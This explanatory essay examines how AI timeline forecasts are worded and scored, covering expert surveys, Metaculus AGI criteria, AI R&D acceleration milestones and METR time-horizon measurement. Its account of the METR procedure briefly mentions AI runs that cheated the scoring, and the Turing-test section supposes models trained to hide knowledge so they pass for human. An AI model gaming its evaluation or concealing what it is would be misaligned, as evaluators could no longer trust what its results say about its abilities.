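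In the preprint of their paper, Grace and colleagues also suggest that people may think of physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks". This would make sense if respondents expected robots to lag behind software. But when the survey asked for an occupation that would be among the last to become fully automatable, the most common answers, 91 of them, were in computing and mathematics. Another 77 were in the sciences and 49 in management. Healthcare, which does involve physical work, came third with 56. Many respondents evidently expected jobs like their own to last longest, and physical work is not what makes those jobs hard to automate.

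That question may have caused part of the gap. Before giving a date for FAOL, respondents estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated. This was good preparation, because the date of full automation depends on the last occupation to be automated. Respondents asked about "every task" without these earlier questions may have pictured a typical task instead of the hardest one.

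Requiring machines to be able to do "every" task is much more demanding than requiring them to be able to do a typical one. Suppose there are 1,000 tasks, and each has a 99.9% chance of being feasible for machines by some year. If the tasks were independent, the chance that machines could do all of them would be 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. The true figure would be higher, because one advance in AI can make many tasks feasible at once. But a respondent who thinks about typical tasks will answer close to 99.9%, much higher than one who looks for exceptions.

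The remaining possible explanation is that respondents read "full automation of labor" as requiring employers to adopt the machines, despite the instruction to ignore adoption. The phrase is easy to read that way. If this is the main cause, the 2116 date mostly measures how slowly respondents expect businesses and laws to change.

Grace and colleagues get a third estimate from asking respondents how far their own area of AI had come toward human-level performance since they began working in it. If progress continued at the same rate, the median area would get there in 19 years, which is much closer to the 24 years for HLMI (tasks) than to the 93 for FAOL. But each respondent assessed only one area, so an answer about speech recognition is not a forecast about surgery.

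AI Impacts could test how much seeing the list of occupations first affects respondents' answers. It could give some respondents the question about FAOL without the list, and others the list followed by the question about tasks.

Respondents do not seem to realize how much their forecasts differ. The survey asked some of them how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when HLMI (tasks) would exist. Only 10% said "a lot" and 44% said "not much", although individual forecasts ranged over many decades.

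### Years or probabilities

Forecasts also differ with the question format. In 2023, the half of the respondents who received fixed probabilities put a 50% chance on HLMI (tasks) by 2040, while the half who received fixed years put it at 2057. The published date of 2047 combines the two.

Random assignment rules out the explanation that one group contained more optimists. Each person kept the same format throughout, and the fixed-years format gave later dates for other questions too. The format effect is 17 years, which is smaller than the gap between tasks and occupations but larger than the widely reported 13-year change between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. That change is still real, because both surveys mixed the formats in the same way. Even the later of the two 2023 answers, 34 years, was sooner than the combined 2022 answer of 37 years.

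Most fixed-years questions in the AI Impacts survey asked about 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, but the one on HLMI (tasks) used 40 instead of 50. This was a mistake in an earlier survey, and Grace and colleagues repeated it on purpose so that they could compare the rounds.

If the gap between tasks and occupations is also just an effect of wording, it would make sense to treat it like the gap between formats and pool the answers to both questions. The forecast probability of HLMI (tasks) by 2047 is 50%. Suppose the forecast for FAOL by that year is 20%. Weighting the questions equally gives a pooled forecast of 35%. Weighting respondents equally gives 41%, because more than twice as many people answered the question about tasks.

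Pooling the answers makes sense only if all respondents were estimating when the same event would happen. If those asked about occupations were estimating when AI would be adopted, the pooled figure is a forecast of neither feasibility nor adoption. This is less of a worry with the two formats, because both groups read an identical definition. Until someone finds out why the answers differ, publishing both dates is safer.

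Even without pooling, turning answers into a single curve takes judgment. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, identifies two steps that require it: fitting a continuous distribution to each person's answers and then combining the distributions. For example, Müller and Bostrom dropped answers of "never" from their averages, while Grace and colleagues replaced them with 100 million years.

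### Comparing one survey with another

In a 2019 survey that 524 researchers answered, Baobao Zhang and colleagues used a definition that requires machines to do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median worker paid to do each one. This fixes two problems with Müller and Bostrom's definition by replacing "most" with 90% and the "typical human" with a paid worker. It does not specify whether a task that occupies millions of people counts for more than one that occupies a dozen. It is also much easier to meet than HLMI (tasks), because machines could permanently fail at almost a tenth of all tasks and still qualify.

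| Survey | Event | Human standard | 50% year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baum and colleagues, 2009 | Third-grade exam | A nine-year-old | 2030 |
| Baum and colleagues, 2009 | Turing test | A person in conversation | 2040 |
| Baum and colleagues, 2009 | Nobel-level research | A top scientist | 2045 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011 | "Human-level machine intelligence" | Not stated | 2050 |
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–2013 | HLMI (professions) | A "typical human" | 2040 |
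| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | HLMI (tasks) | Human workers, at every task | 2047 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | FAOL | Human workers, in every occupation | 2116 |

Researchers expected "HLMI" by 2040 in the 2013 survey and by 2047 in the 2023 survey, but this doesn't show that they became more pessimistic during a decade of rapid progress, because the 2023 survey used the name for a much harder event. Müller and Bostrom also used only fixed probabilities, the format that produces earlier dates. Respondents given that format in 2023 also answered 2040, so they expected machines to do every task by the year in which the earlier group had expected them to do most professions. Even this comparison is rough, because the two surveys drew on different people and combined their answers differently.

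The RAND report by Sarma and colleagues mixes up the definitions. Its summary correctly describes the HLMI of expert surveys as machines outperforming humans at every task. But its chapter on forecasting methods presents the 69-year gap from AI Impacts as the difference between FAOL and machines able to do "most human professions at least as well as a typical human". That wording comes from Müller and Bostrom, and nobody in the AI Impacts survey gave a date for that event.

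The mistake makes a puzzling result look ordinary, because anyone would expect machines to take longer to master all occupations than to reach a typical standard in most of them. A reader of that chapter would conclude that respondents were sensibly distinguishing an easy event from a hard one, when they gave very different dates for two events that should nearly coincide. The reader would also think that 2047 was the date for typical performance in most professions, though researchers who expect machines to do every task by 2047 presumably expect that easier event sooner.

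The mix-up also affects how the report ranks other definitions. One recent standard requires AI to match the best human professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks. Sarma and colleagues describe it as a higher bar than HLMI because it compares AI with experts rather than typical practitioners. It is a higher bar than HLMI (professions), but it is doubtful that it is higher than HLMI (tasks), which also covers physical work and allows no exceptions.

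Large language models wrote the first drafts of the RAND report. Sarma and colleagues list conflated concepts among the errors they found and corrected, but they may have missed this one. A human author could just as easily have made this mistake, since the two definitions share a name and an abbreviation.

### Forecasts that somebody can check

Alongside the general questions, Grace and colleagues asked about 39 specific tasks, such as folding laundry, writing a song that passes for a new one by a famous artist, and building a payment website from scratch. Each respondent received four tasks, so each task got about 250 answers. Respondents gave all but six of the tasks at least a 50% chance of becoming feasible within ten years.

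A judge needs only one clear success to conclude that a specific task is feasible, but a lack of success proves little, because it may be that no well-funded lab has tried. The difficulty is reversed for HLMI (tasks). A judge can show that it has not arrived by finding one task that machines clearly cannot do, but would have to check every task to confirm that it has.

Forecasts for specific tasks have also been steadier. Between 2022 and 2023, the forecasts for the 32 tasks that appeared in both surveys moved earlier by one year on average, and 11 of them moved later, while the forecast for HLMI (tasks) moved 13 years earlier and the one for FAOL moved 48 years earlier. Part of the difference is arithmetic, because a date only eight years away cannot move 13 years earlier. The remaining wait fell by about a third in both general forecasts, from 37 to 24 years for HLMI (tasks) and from 142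 to 93 years for FAOL. This suggests that something common to both questions changed, perhaps the general mood after the release of ChatGPT.

Of all the tasks, respondents in 2023 expected AI to take longest to solve long-standing open problems in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem. They gave it a 50% chance of doing so within 27 years, or by around 2050. The equivalent forecasts were 22 years for producing theorems good enough for top mathematics journals and 17 years for installing the electrical wiring in a house.

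The mathematics took about three years. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of another, the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge found the proof working with Anthropic's model Claude.

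Alpöge published the proof as 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a mathematical argument. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct. Volunteers had first confirmed that the code compiled. They then used two independent tools to compare the theorem at the end of Alpöge's code with the statement of the Riemann hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, which experts had already vetted. Finally, they ran the proof through several checking programs, some written by outside developers in other programming languages.

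Few forecasting questions have such a clear outcome. The event had an exact definition long before anyone made the forecast, and the judges did not need to agree on what intelligence is.

If the researchers had thought a solution equally likely in every year, a median of 27 years would imply a chance of about 7% within three years (1 − 0.5^(3/27)). Well-calibrated forecasters should see a surprise that large about once in fourteen questions, so this result alone does not prove that the researchers were badly calibrated. Showing whether they usually expect progress too late would require scoring their forecasts for many of the 39 tasks. The survey makes this possible for the tasks but has nothing comparable for the general questions.

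The 2026 results also make it possible to score the experts Sarma and colleagues describe, who were divided in 2025. If a judge counts either result, an expert who gave AI an 81% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem by 2040 gets a Brier score of 0.04, and one who gave it 30% gets 0.49. Before the outcome, nobody could tell whether the lower forecast reflected better judgment or just more caution.

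A strict judge might still hesitate over what "AI solving" a problem means. *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* (Yates, 2026) quotes Alpöge's announcement: "I believe I have, working with Claude, discovered a proof". If the rule required the machine to work alone, the judge would have to find out what Alpöge contributed. If it required official recognition, the verdict would be delayed. *Riemann hypothesis proof with Claude is certified in Lean* (Radar Digital, 2026) reports that, as of November 25, the proof still lacked a definitive explanation for human readers and recognition from the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for each of the seven problems. With a deadline of 2040, a delay of a few years would not change the score.

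The result is much less useful for judging the forecast of HLMI (tasks) by 2047, because the definition covers every task, and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis is no evidence that a machine can do others, such as wiring a house. Researchers had expected this task to be among the last that machines would accomplish, though, so anyone who shared that expectation has a reason to move the HLMI date earlier.

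## A checklist of tests: Metaculus's questions on general AI

AI Impacts asked researchers about single tasks, which are easy to judge but narrow, and about every task at once, which nobody could check. Users of Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, instead drew up short lists of checkable tasks and counted a machine as general AI once it could do everything on a list. A user named Anthony opened the easier of the two main questions, *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020), on January 18. Anthony noted a "stunning diversity of opinion" in published surveys, one of which was apparently Müller and Bostrom's, and hoped forecasters could narrow the range.

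### Four tests for one system

To resolve this question (the weak question), a single system has to pass four tests.

| Test | What the system must do | What it probably stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Turing test | Reliably pass a test "of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize" | Holding an open conversation |
| Winograd schemas | Score 90% on a robust set that people also answer at 90% or better | Everyday knowledge |
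| SAT mathematics | Reach the 75th percentile of that year's students from images of the pages, with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data | Solving unfamiliar problems |
| Montezuma's Revenge | Learn this Atari game from the screen and standard controls, and explore all 24 rooms within 100 hours of play | Learning a new skill with little feedback |

Anthony did not explain the choice of tests, but the reasons are easy to guess. A Winograd schema is a sentence with an ambiguous pronoun, such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big." Grammar alone doesn't show that "it" means the trophy. Montezuma's Revenge requires long-term planning. According to *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026), the player must collect at least three of four keys to finish the first level, and must keep two unused until the third-to-last room. A program that learns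 by trial and error gets little feedback along the way that saving keys helps.

Anthony described all four tests as "easily completable by a typical college-educated human". This is doubtful for the SAT, because three quarters of the students who take it score below the 75th percentile.

With only these tests, a developer could have combined a chatbot with an Atari program and called the result general. Anthony therefore required a "unified" system, integrated enough to explain its reasoning on an SAT problem, for example, or to identify objects while playing the game. This excludes a bundle of specialized programs but does not guarantee generality, because a company could train one neural network on all four tests and the network might still be useless at a fifth. The requirement is also hard to apply to today's AI agents, which can write and run programs. If a language model writes a separate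 program to explore the game and then reports on its progress, a judge could reasonably rule either way on whether the system is unified.

The question resolves if somebody demonstrates such a system, or if its developers make a "confident credible statement" that it meets the criteria. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that the September 2026 announcements named no definition or test. Announcements like these would not be enough. If people dispute a claim, Anthony chooses two AI experts and the three of them vote on it. The resolution date is the day the system and its capabilities are first described publicly.

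### The harder question

Seven months later, Matthew Barnett opened a harder version (the strong question), *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020). Its tests need only be "completable by at least some humans", so the AI is compared with someone closer to a specialist than to a typical graduate.

The strong question begins with a two-hour adversarial Turing test in which participants can exchange text, images and audio. The judges are instructed to ask difficult questions and unmask the machine. According to a March 2026 copy of the criteria in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question*, one success is enough if Metaculus's administrators consider the test well designed. This is easier to apply than Anthony's "reliably", which does not specify how many successes the system needs.

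The system must also control a robot well enough to assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari from instructions written for people. The weak question has no such test of manual skill. For breadth of knowledge, the system must average at least 90% on a set of exam-style questions by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues. For programming, it must solve 90% of the interview-level problems in the APPS benchmark, and only its first attempt at each problem counts. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a prediction-market copy of Barnett's question, gives this programming requirement in full. It can be resolved by a demonstration, a statement by the developers, or a vote by Barnett and two experts.

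Manifold's copy also requires at least 75% in every subject of the Hendrycks set, which the March 2026 text does not. A system that scored 91% in 56 of the 57 subjects and 40% in the last would average just over 90%, so it would pass under the newer wording and fail under the older one. Kruel's list of four fields left open whether a high average could make up for a weak field.

### What forecasters predicted

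In mid-2026 the median forecast on Metaculus was September 3, 2027 for the weak question and November 8, 2030 for the strong one. About 1,800 people had forecast the first and 1,900 the second. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* gives three medians from the weak question's early history.

| Date of forecast | Weak question | Strong question | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
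| Early 2020 | About 2050 | – | The Decoder |
| 2022 | October 2042 | – | The Decoder |
| 2023 | January 2026 | – | The Decoder |
| Early 2025 | – | April 2030 | Metaculus |
| Mid-2025 | February 2027 | – | Metaculus |
| End of October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 | Metaculus |
| March 2026 | – | September 2032 | Longterm Wiki |
| Mid-2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 | Metaculus |

Neither question had resolved by mid-2026. On September 4, the AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) still listed the "weakly-general AI" question as pending. Mid-2026 forecasts gave the weak question a 25% chance of resolving by September 23, 2026 and a 25% chance of resolving after November 1, 2029.

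AI improved a great deal after 2023, yet the forecast date for weakly general AI moved later. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, pointed this out in March 2026, citing Stefan Schubert. According to Blockchain.News' *Weak AGI Criteria Debate* (2026), Mollick said forecasters expected weak AGI later than they had before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. He presumably meant just before the release, since the median forecast had been 2042 earlier in 2022.

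### Three tests out of four

A month earlier, Mollick had counted three of the four tests as met, all but the Atari game. Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) reports that he credited GPT-4.5 with the Turing test, GPT-3 with the Winograd schemas and GPT-4 with the SAT.

Anthony asked for a single system, and these are three. That can't be the main obstacle, because newer models usually keep the language and mathematics skills of older ones. Checking whether the earlier results met the criteria at all is more important.

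The evidence for GPT-4.5 comes from *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025), in which participants chatted with a person and a machine at the same time for five minutes, then judged which was the human. They chose GPT-4.5 over the real person 73% of the time when it had instructions to adopt a humanlike persona.

The Loebner Prize was a yearly contest for humanlike chatbots, and its finals were much tougher. A 2023 LessWrong post, *On the Loebner Silver Prize*, describes four expert judges who each questioned a bot and a person for 25 minutes. To win silver, the bot had to fool half of them. If GPT-4.5 kept its 73% rate under those conditions, it would fool at least two of the four judges about 94% of the time. Its rate might fall, though, because judges with more time can find a weak point and keep testing it, which is why the post calls this the hardest of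 the four tests.

The post also notes that even a perfect imitation would sometimes lose. If judges could not tell the bot from a person and guessed at random, the bot would fool fewer than two of the four judges in about 31% of contests (5 cases out of 16). It is therefore unclear whether "reliably" means winning most contests or doing as well as a person would over many of them.

A Finnish experiment illustrates a related problem with deciding what counts as a pass. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) found that the judges' final verdicts in 36 games were right 17 times, wrong 16 times and undecided 3 times. The model met the preregistered pass mark, but 36 games are too few to rule out a modest ability to spot the machine. A pass mark based on judges doing no better than chance is easier to meet with fewer games.

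Whether GPT-4's SAT result counts depends on its training data. The exams from 2015 to 2020 had circulated for years by the time OpenAI trained the model, and outsiders cannot check whether it saw fewer than ten of them. A good score on the small original set of Winograd schemas would not be enough, because Anthony asked for a "robust" version such as the larger Winogrande. Current models would probably do well on a fresh test of either kind, but Mollick's examples do not show that any one system has met the written criteria.

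The remaining test is Montezuma's Revenge. Specialized programs have explored the whole first level, but slowly. *TopoExplore* (2026) reports that one of them, Go-Explore, reached the last of the 24 rooms in 62% of runs. Those runs took a median of 42 million frames to get there. The console shows 60 frames a second, so Anthony's 100 hours allow 21.6 million frames, about half as many. Go-Explore also can't take the SAT, which is another test on the checklist.

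A language model that finished the first level of the game would not meet the requirement, because a player can finish the level after visiting only 15 rooms. Anthony's rules limit the number of SAT exams in the training data but don't mention maps or walkthroughs, so a model could have read exactly where the keys are and still qualify as having "learned" the game.

Speed was another obstacle. The designer and researcher Andy Matuschak was fairly confident that a specially trained GPT-4 could pass the other three tests, but thought it responded too slowly to play the game in real time. He suggested running it on a dedicated machine and using one token per button press. A company has little reason to solve this engineering problem unless it is interested in a forty-year-old game.

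### "Not achieved" and "not tested"

An open question on Metaculus could mean that a lab tried its best model on the game and failed, or that nobody tried. The title is now about when a system will be "devised, tested, and publicly announced", so both cases count as "not yet". The difference matters to readers who mainly want to know what AI can do.

Suppose there is a 90% chance that some lab could build a qualifying system by the end of a given year, and a 40% chance that a lab able to do so would run all four tests and publish the results. The right forecast for the question is 0.9 × 0.4 = 36%. Someone who reads 36% as the chance that the capability exists will greatly underestimate AI's capabilities. In the discussion *Is weakly general AI already possible?*, one participant argued similarly that if OpenAI could already build such a system, most of the remaining uncertainty was about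 when anyone would find it worthwhile.

Grace and colleagues avoided this problem by asking about feasibility, which is hard to judge afterwards. Metaculus's approach produces a date that a judge can find, but that date depends on the interests of whoever might run the tests as well as on AI progress.

Companies may also train their products in ways that make them worse at passing for human. If a judge asks for a chemical weapon recipe, a chatbot's standard lecture about safety may reveal that it is a machine, and a much more capable model with the same training would fail too. Steve Worswick, who created the chatbot that won a lesser Loebner prize in 2018, pointed out that a bot can also seem inhuman by knowing too much. Few people can give the exact population of Norway, for example. Developers could train a model to hide such knowledge, but this would make it less useful to customers.

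### When criteria go out of date

Anthony relied on the Loebner Prize to define the Turing test, much as the wheat question relied on a commodity exchange. But the prize's organizers held the last contest in 2019, in a new format without judges. Anyone can still stage a test "of the type" that would have won silver, but they have to decide how expert the judges should be. Metaculus's administrators have said they expect reasonably well-informed judges who try to expose the machine.

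Metaculus opened a question about the prize itself, *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* (2021), two years after the last contest. Five people made forecasts, with a median of July 2031. Metaculus resolved the question as "Ambiguous" about a month after it opened.

Metaculus' *Will the "silver" Turing Test be passed by 2026?* attracted much more interest. Its 791 forecasters gave a median chance of 60%. By December 2024 the question had closed to new forecasts but was still awaiting resolution. If no machine has passed because nobody held a suitable contest, a judge could resolve the question as "no" or as "ambiguous", which would leave it unscored. A forecaster who said 60% gets a Brier score of 0.16 for "yes" and 0.36 for "no". A "no" would partly penalize forecasters for overestimating how many people want to organize Turing tests.

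Criteria can also go out of date when test material becomes widely available. The longer an exam is online, the more chances developers have to include it in training data, perhaps by accident. The SAT criterion's limit of ten exams is meant to prevent this, but it is hard to verify. Newly written problems would test the same skill more reliably. The strong question's toy Ferrari test has also aged slightly, since the link to the model car's assembly guides in the March 2026 text leads to an archived copy of the manufacturer's website.

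Question writers can fix some of this by allowing substitutes. Barnett accepts "the equivalent of" the Ferrari model, so the test can still be run if the manufacturer stops selling it. The weak question names one Atari game and allows no substitute. Allowing substitutes keeps a question usable for longer but gives the judge more discretion.

### Forecasting the criteria or the idea

Users disagree about what these medians measure. Some insist that forecasts on the weak question are about four specific tests, and that calling them AGI forecasts is misleading. Others doubt that most forecasters have read the criteria, and suspect that many give a date for their own idea of AGI.

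At least some forecasters read the detailed criteria. On Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, one trader bet against it because of two of Metaculus's criteria, Montezuma's Revenge and the "unified" requirement. But the Manifold market depended on whether industry experts agreed that weak AGI had arrived. Another trader refused to bet because they thought "industry experts" would be biased.

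The dates may have moved later after 2023 because forecasters noticed that nobody was running the remaining test, or because they had overreacted to ChatGPT and GPT-4. Comparing the two questions is a little more informative. Between the end of October 2025 and mid-2026, the strong median moved about two and a half years earlier, and the weak one only six weeks. If forecasters had based their forecasts on a general impression of AI progress, the weak date would probably have moved more, although a date two years away has less room to move.

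Critics also disagree about whether the criteria are too easy or too hard. Some find them too easy. Most of the tests are short, so a machine could pass them all and still be unable to run a project that takes weeks. Traders in a very small Manifold market, *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, gave a 76% chance that the market's creator would not be comfortable calling the first qualifying system AGI. The creator worried that a rigid system, unable to develop new abilities for itself, might pass.

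Others find the tests too odd. A system that could do all office work would fail the weak question if nobody taught it to play Montezuma's Revenge, an old video game, and the strong question if it could not assemble a toy car. One participant in *Is weakly general AI already possible?* thought it would be "amusing" if a text-based system failed on the "technicality" of the video game.

Both complaints can be right. The weak question is also an exception to Sarma and colleagues' rule that operational definitions bring dates forward, because an unpopular test can delay the date even when people would otherwise agree that the machine is general enough.

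A question's label can differ from what its criteria describe. Matuschak already considered GPT-4 "a weak, slow, amnesiac AGI" and thought a system meeting the strong criteria would be closer to a weak superintelligence. On this view, the strong question's forecasters were predicting when something beyond AGI would arrive. The Alignment Forum post *Forecasting AGI* prefers a Manifold question about AI that can do "any intellectual task that a human being can", because it seems closer to what AGI means. But a judge would find that wording about as hard to apply as Kruel's.

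### Questions that inherit a definition

Metaculus also asks what will happen after AGI arrives, and the answers depend on when AGI counts as having arrived. In mid-2026, 357 forecasters gave a median of 28.1 months between the creation of a "(weak)" AGI and the first superintelligent AI. Suppose a lab could have passed all four tests in 2026, superintelligence arrives in 2030, and nobody runs the Atari test until 2029. The true gap in capability would be four years, but the gap measured by the question's criteria would be about one year. If nobody ever runs the test, the question has no answer even after superintelligence arrives.

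The medians are hard to reconcile. Adding 28.1 months to September 2027 gives January 2030, ten months before the median date for the strong question. At the end of October 2025, the same calculation gave July 2030, nearly three years before the strong question's date. Forecasters were not necessarily inconsistent, because different people answered each question and the sum of two medians is not generally the median of the sum. Forecasters may also expect a superintelligence that cannot assemble a model car. But one would also expect this gap if people answering the linked question pictured a more impressive "weak AGI" than the criteria describe.

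Another set of questions covers economic growth, employment, poverty, mind uploading and human extinction "five years after AGI". In mid-2026, the median forecasts included average world economic growth of 7.41% a year and a US employment-to-population ratio of 39.7%. If the strong question's criteria determine when AGI arrives, the five years could begin on the day a robot finishes a toy Ferrari, even if AI has already replaced many office workers. Most of the fall in employment might come before that day, and the forecast for five years later would then be of little use for judging how quickly AI displaces workers. Only 28 people had forecast the employment question, so a few who assumed a different starting point could have shifted its median.

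## Milestones tied to research and engineering

An AI that could neither assemble a model car nor play Montezuma's Revenge might still be able to improve AI. If it did AI research well, it would help build a successor that would be better at research, and within a few generations AI might have the skills the original lacked. This is the reason to ask about research and engineering ability separately from general ability, as Muehlhauser's "technology design" wording did.

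*Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) divides this feedback loop into three stages. More capable AI supplies more research labor, the labor adds to total research effort (which also includes computing power for experiments), and the effort produces more capable AI. Whether progress accelerates depends on how strong each stage is. Suppose a company needs 12 months to build its next AI, and each generation doubles the speed of research. Later generations take 6 months, 3 months and so on, so all of them, including the first, fit within 24 months. But if each generation also needs twice as much research as the one before, every generation takes 12 months and progress never accelerates.

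Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* examines two obstacles to such an explosion. A fixed number of chips limits how many experiments a company can run at once, and training a new system can take months. Forethought finds plausible ways around both, because better algorithms have historically made experiments and training runs more efficient. Davidson notes that AI progress has recently doubled in speed without running out of computing power, which counts against the strongest version of the first obstacle. A shortage of computing power could still slow progress later.

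### From all of science to one company's staff

In 2021 Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy, proposed the milestone PASTA, or "Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement". PASTA is AI that can automate essentially all the human activities needed to speed up science and technology. It can be a collection of systems, so the definition has no equivalent of Metaculus's "unified" requirement. But the definition doesn't specify how large the speed-up must be. A 5% increase in the rate of discovery might qualify as well as a hundredfold increase, though only the hundredfold increase would clearly bring the transformed world that interested Karnofsky.

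Greenblatt (2024), in *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration*, included the size of the speed-up in the definition. For example, AI accelerates research labor fivefold if it is as useful to an AI company as having its employees work five times faster. The definition allows the company to spend as much on computing for AI assistance as it spends on salaries.

Greenblatt warns that making labor five times faster does not make research five times faster. Suppose researchers spend five weeks of a ten-week project thinking and coding, and the other five waiting for experiments to finish. If they work five times as fast, the thinking and coding take one week but the waiting still takes five, so the project takes six weeks and is only about 1.7 times faster.

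Researchers disagree widely about the size of this effect. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that a labor speedup of about 5x would double the overall pace of AI progress, and that the AI Futures Project's forecasting model would require about 8x. Anthropic's own statements imply about 40x. Forecasters who predict that AI will make research "twice as fast" therefore need to specify whether they mean labor or progress.

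The AI Futures Project, led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, defines two of its milestones by what a company would rather give up.

| Milestone | Comparator | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| PASTA (2021) | People doing science and engineering | AI can do essentially everything needed to speed up progress |
| Labor acceleration (2024) | An AI company's own employees | AI is as useful as making them a chosen number of times faster |
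| Automated Coder | A company's human software engineers | The company would rather fire them all than stop using AI for coding |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | The best human researchers in the world, without AI | The company would rather rely on AI researchers alone |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI | Top human experts | AI is better at virtually all tasks |

The wording for the Automated Coder comes from *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer* (2026). AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) describes the same milestone more briefly as "full automation of coding", which is a harder standard. Suppose a company produces 100 units of useful code a week with engineers and AI together, 30 with engineers alone and 40 with AI alone. It would rather lose the engineers than the AI, so the Automated Coder milestone has been met. But losing the engineers would cut output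 by 60%, so coding is far from fully automated.

Companies will rarely face such a choice, so the clairvoyant might not learn from future newspapers which option a company would have preferred. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog suggested comparing a company's spending on AI with its payroll instead, partly because labor laws make layoffs a poor measure. Spending is easier to observe, but it depends on prices. If the price of AI halved and the company used the same amount, the company would be further from the milestone even though the AI was no worse.

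The definition of Top-Expert-Dominating AI has also changed. *Q1 2026 timelines update* (2026) required it to be "at least as good as" top experts at virtually all "cognitive tasks". *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), published in November, requires it to be better than them at virtually all "tasks", and also describes it as AI that can automate all white-collar work. The new wording presumably isn't meant to add physical work such as plumbing, but a judge who had only the definition couldn't be sure. Another reader of the blog objected that there is no agreed proportion for "virtually", which is the problem Müller and Bostrom had with "most".

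In August 2026, Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029. By November 10, all the forecasters in the group thought it would probably arrive in 2027, assuming nobody deliberately slowed AI development much. They put the chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028 at 35% to 65%.

Their main reason was *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR estimated capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues translate this into a speed-up of 1.7 times due to AI, presumably because 2^0.8 is about 1.7.

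Outsiders can't repeat METR's assessment, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. A forecasting question could still use METR's published estimate to decide the outcome, but forecasters would then be predicting METR's judgment as well as the pace of research.

### How to measure a time horizon

METR's best-known measure depends much less on confidential evidence. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced the time horizon, which is the length of task that an AI completes at a stated success rate. Task length is measured by the time a human professional needs, not the time the AI spends. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure.

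1. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do each task as quickly as they can. They have about five years of relevant experience on average. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if three people finish in 1, 2 and 4 hours, the task counts as a two-hour task (the cube root of 1 × 2 × 4).
2. METR gives the AI largely the same instructions and tools, and runs it on each task six times. Reviewers look for runs in which the AI cheated the scoring.
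3. METR fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to predict the AI's chance of success from the logarithm of the human time.
4. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% time horizon is where it crosses 80%.

Suppose a model succeeds on 94% of 15-minute tasks, 80% of one-hour tasks, 50% of four-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks. These results fit a curve where the chance of success on a task that takes a person t hours is 4/(4 + t). The model's 50% time horizon is four hours and its 80% time horizon is one hour.

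The choice of success rate matters just as much for real models. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) lists METR's figures for OpenAI's GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at a 50% success rate and 25 minutes at 80%. Someone who needs reliable work might want the 99% figure, which would be 2.4 minutes in the invented example. METR does not report a 99% figure because measuring it would take many more tasks, most of them very short.

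A model with a 50% success rate at a given task length may also succeed every time on some tasks of that length and fail every time on others. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. With ten tries at each task, it would solve at most about two thirds of them, because extra tries don't help with tasks it always fails. If every try had an independent 50% chance of success, it would solve 99.9%.

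### The latest figures and their limits

By early 2026 the best models were finishing nearly all of METR's tasks. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a 50% time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had few very long tasks, and for many of them it had estimated how long a human would take instead of timing someone. In May METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

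METR published an update with longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on November 20. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the time horizon has been doubling roughly every 3.6 months. These figures are consistent with GPT-5's time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. Growing from there to 40 hours takes about 4.1 doublings, or 15 months at that rate, and OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, about 15 months before the update.

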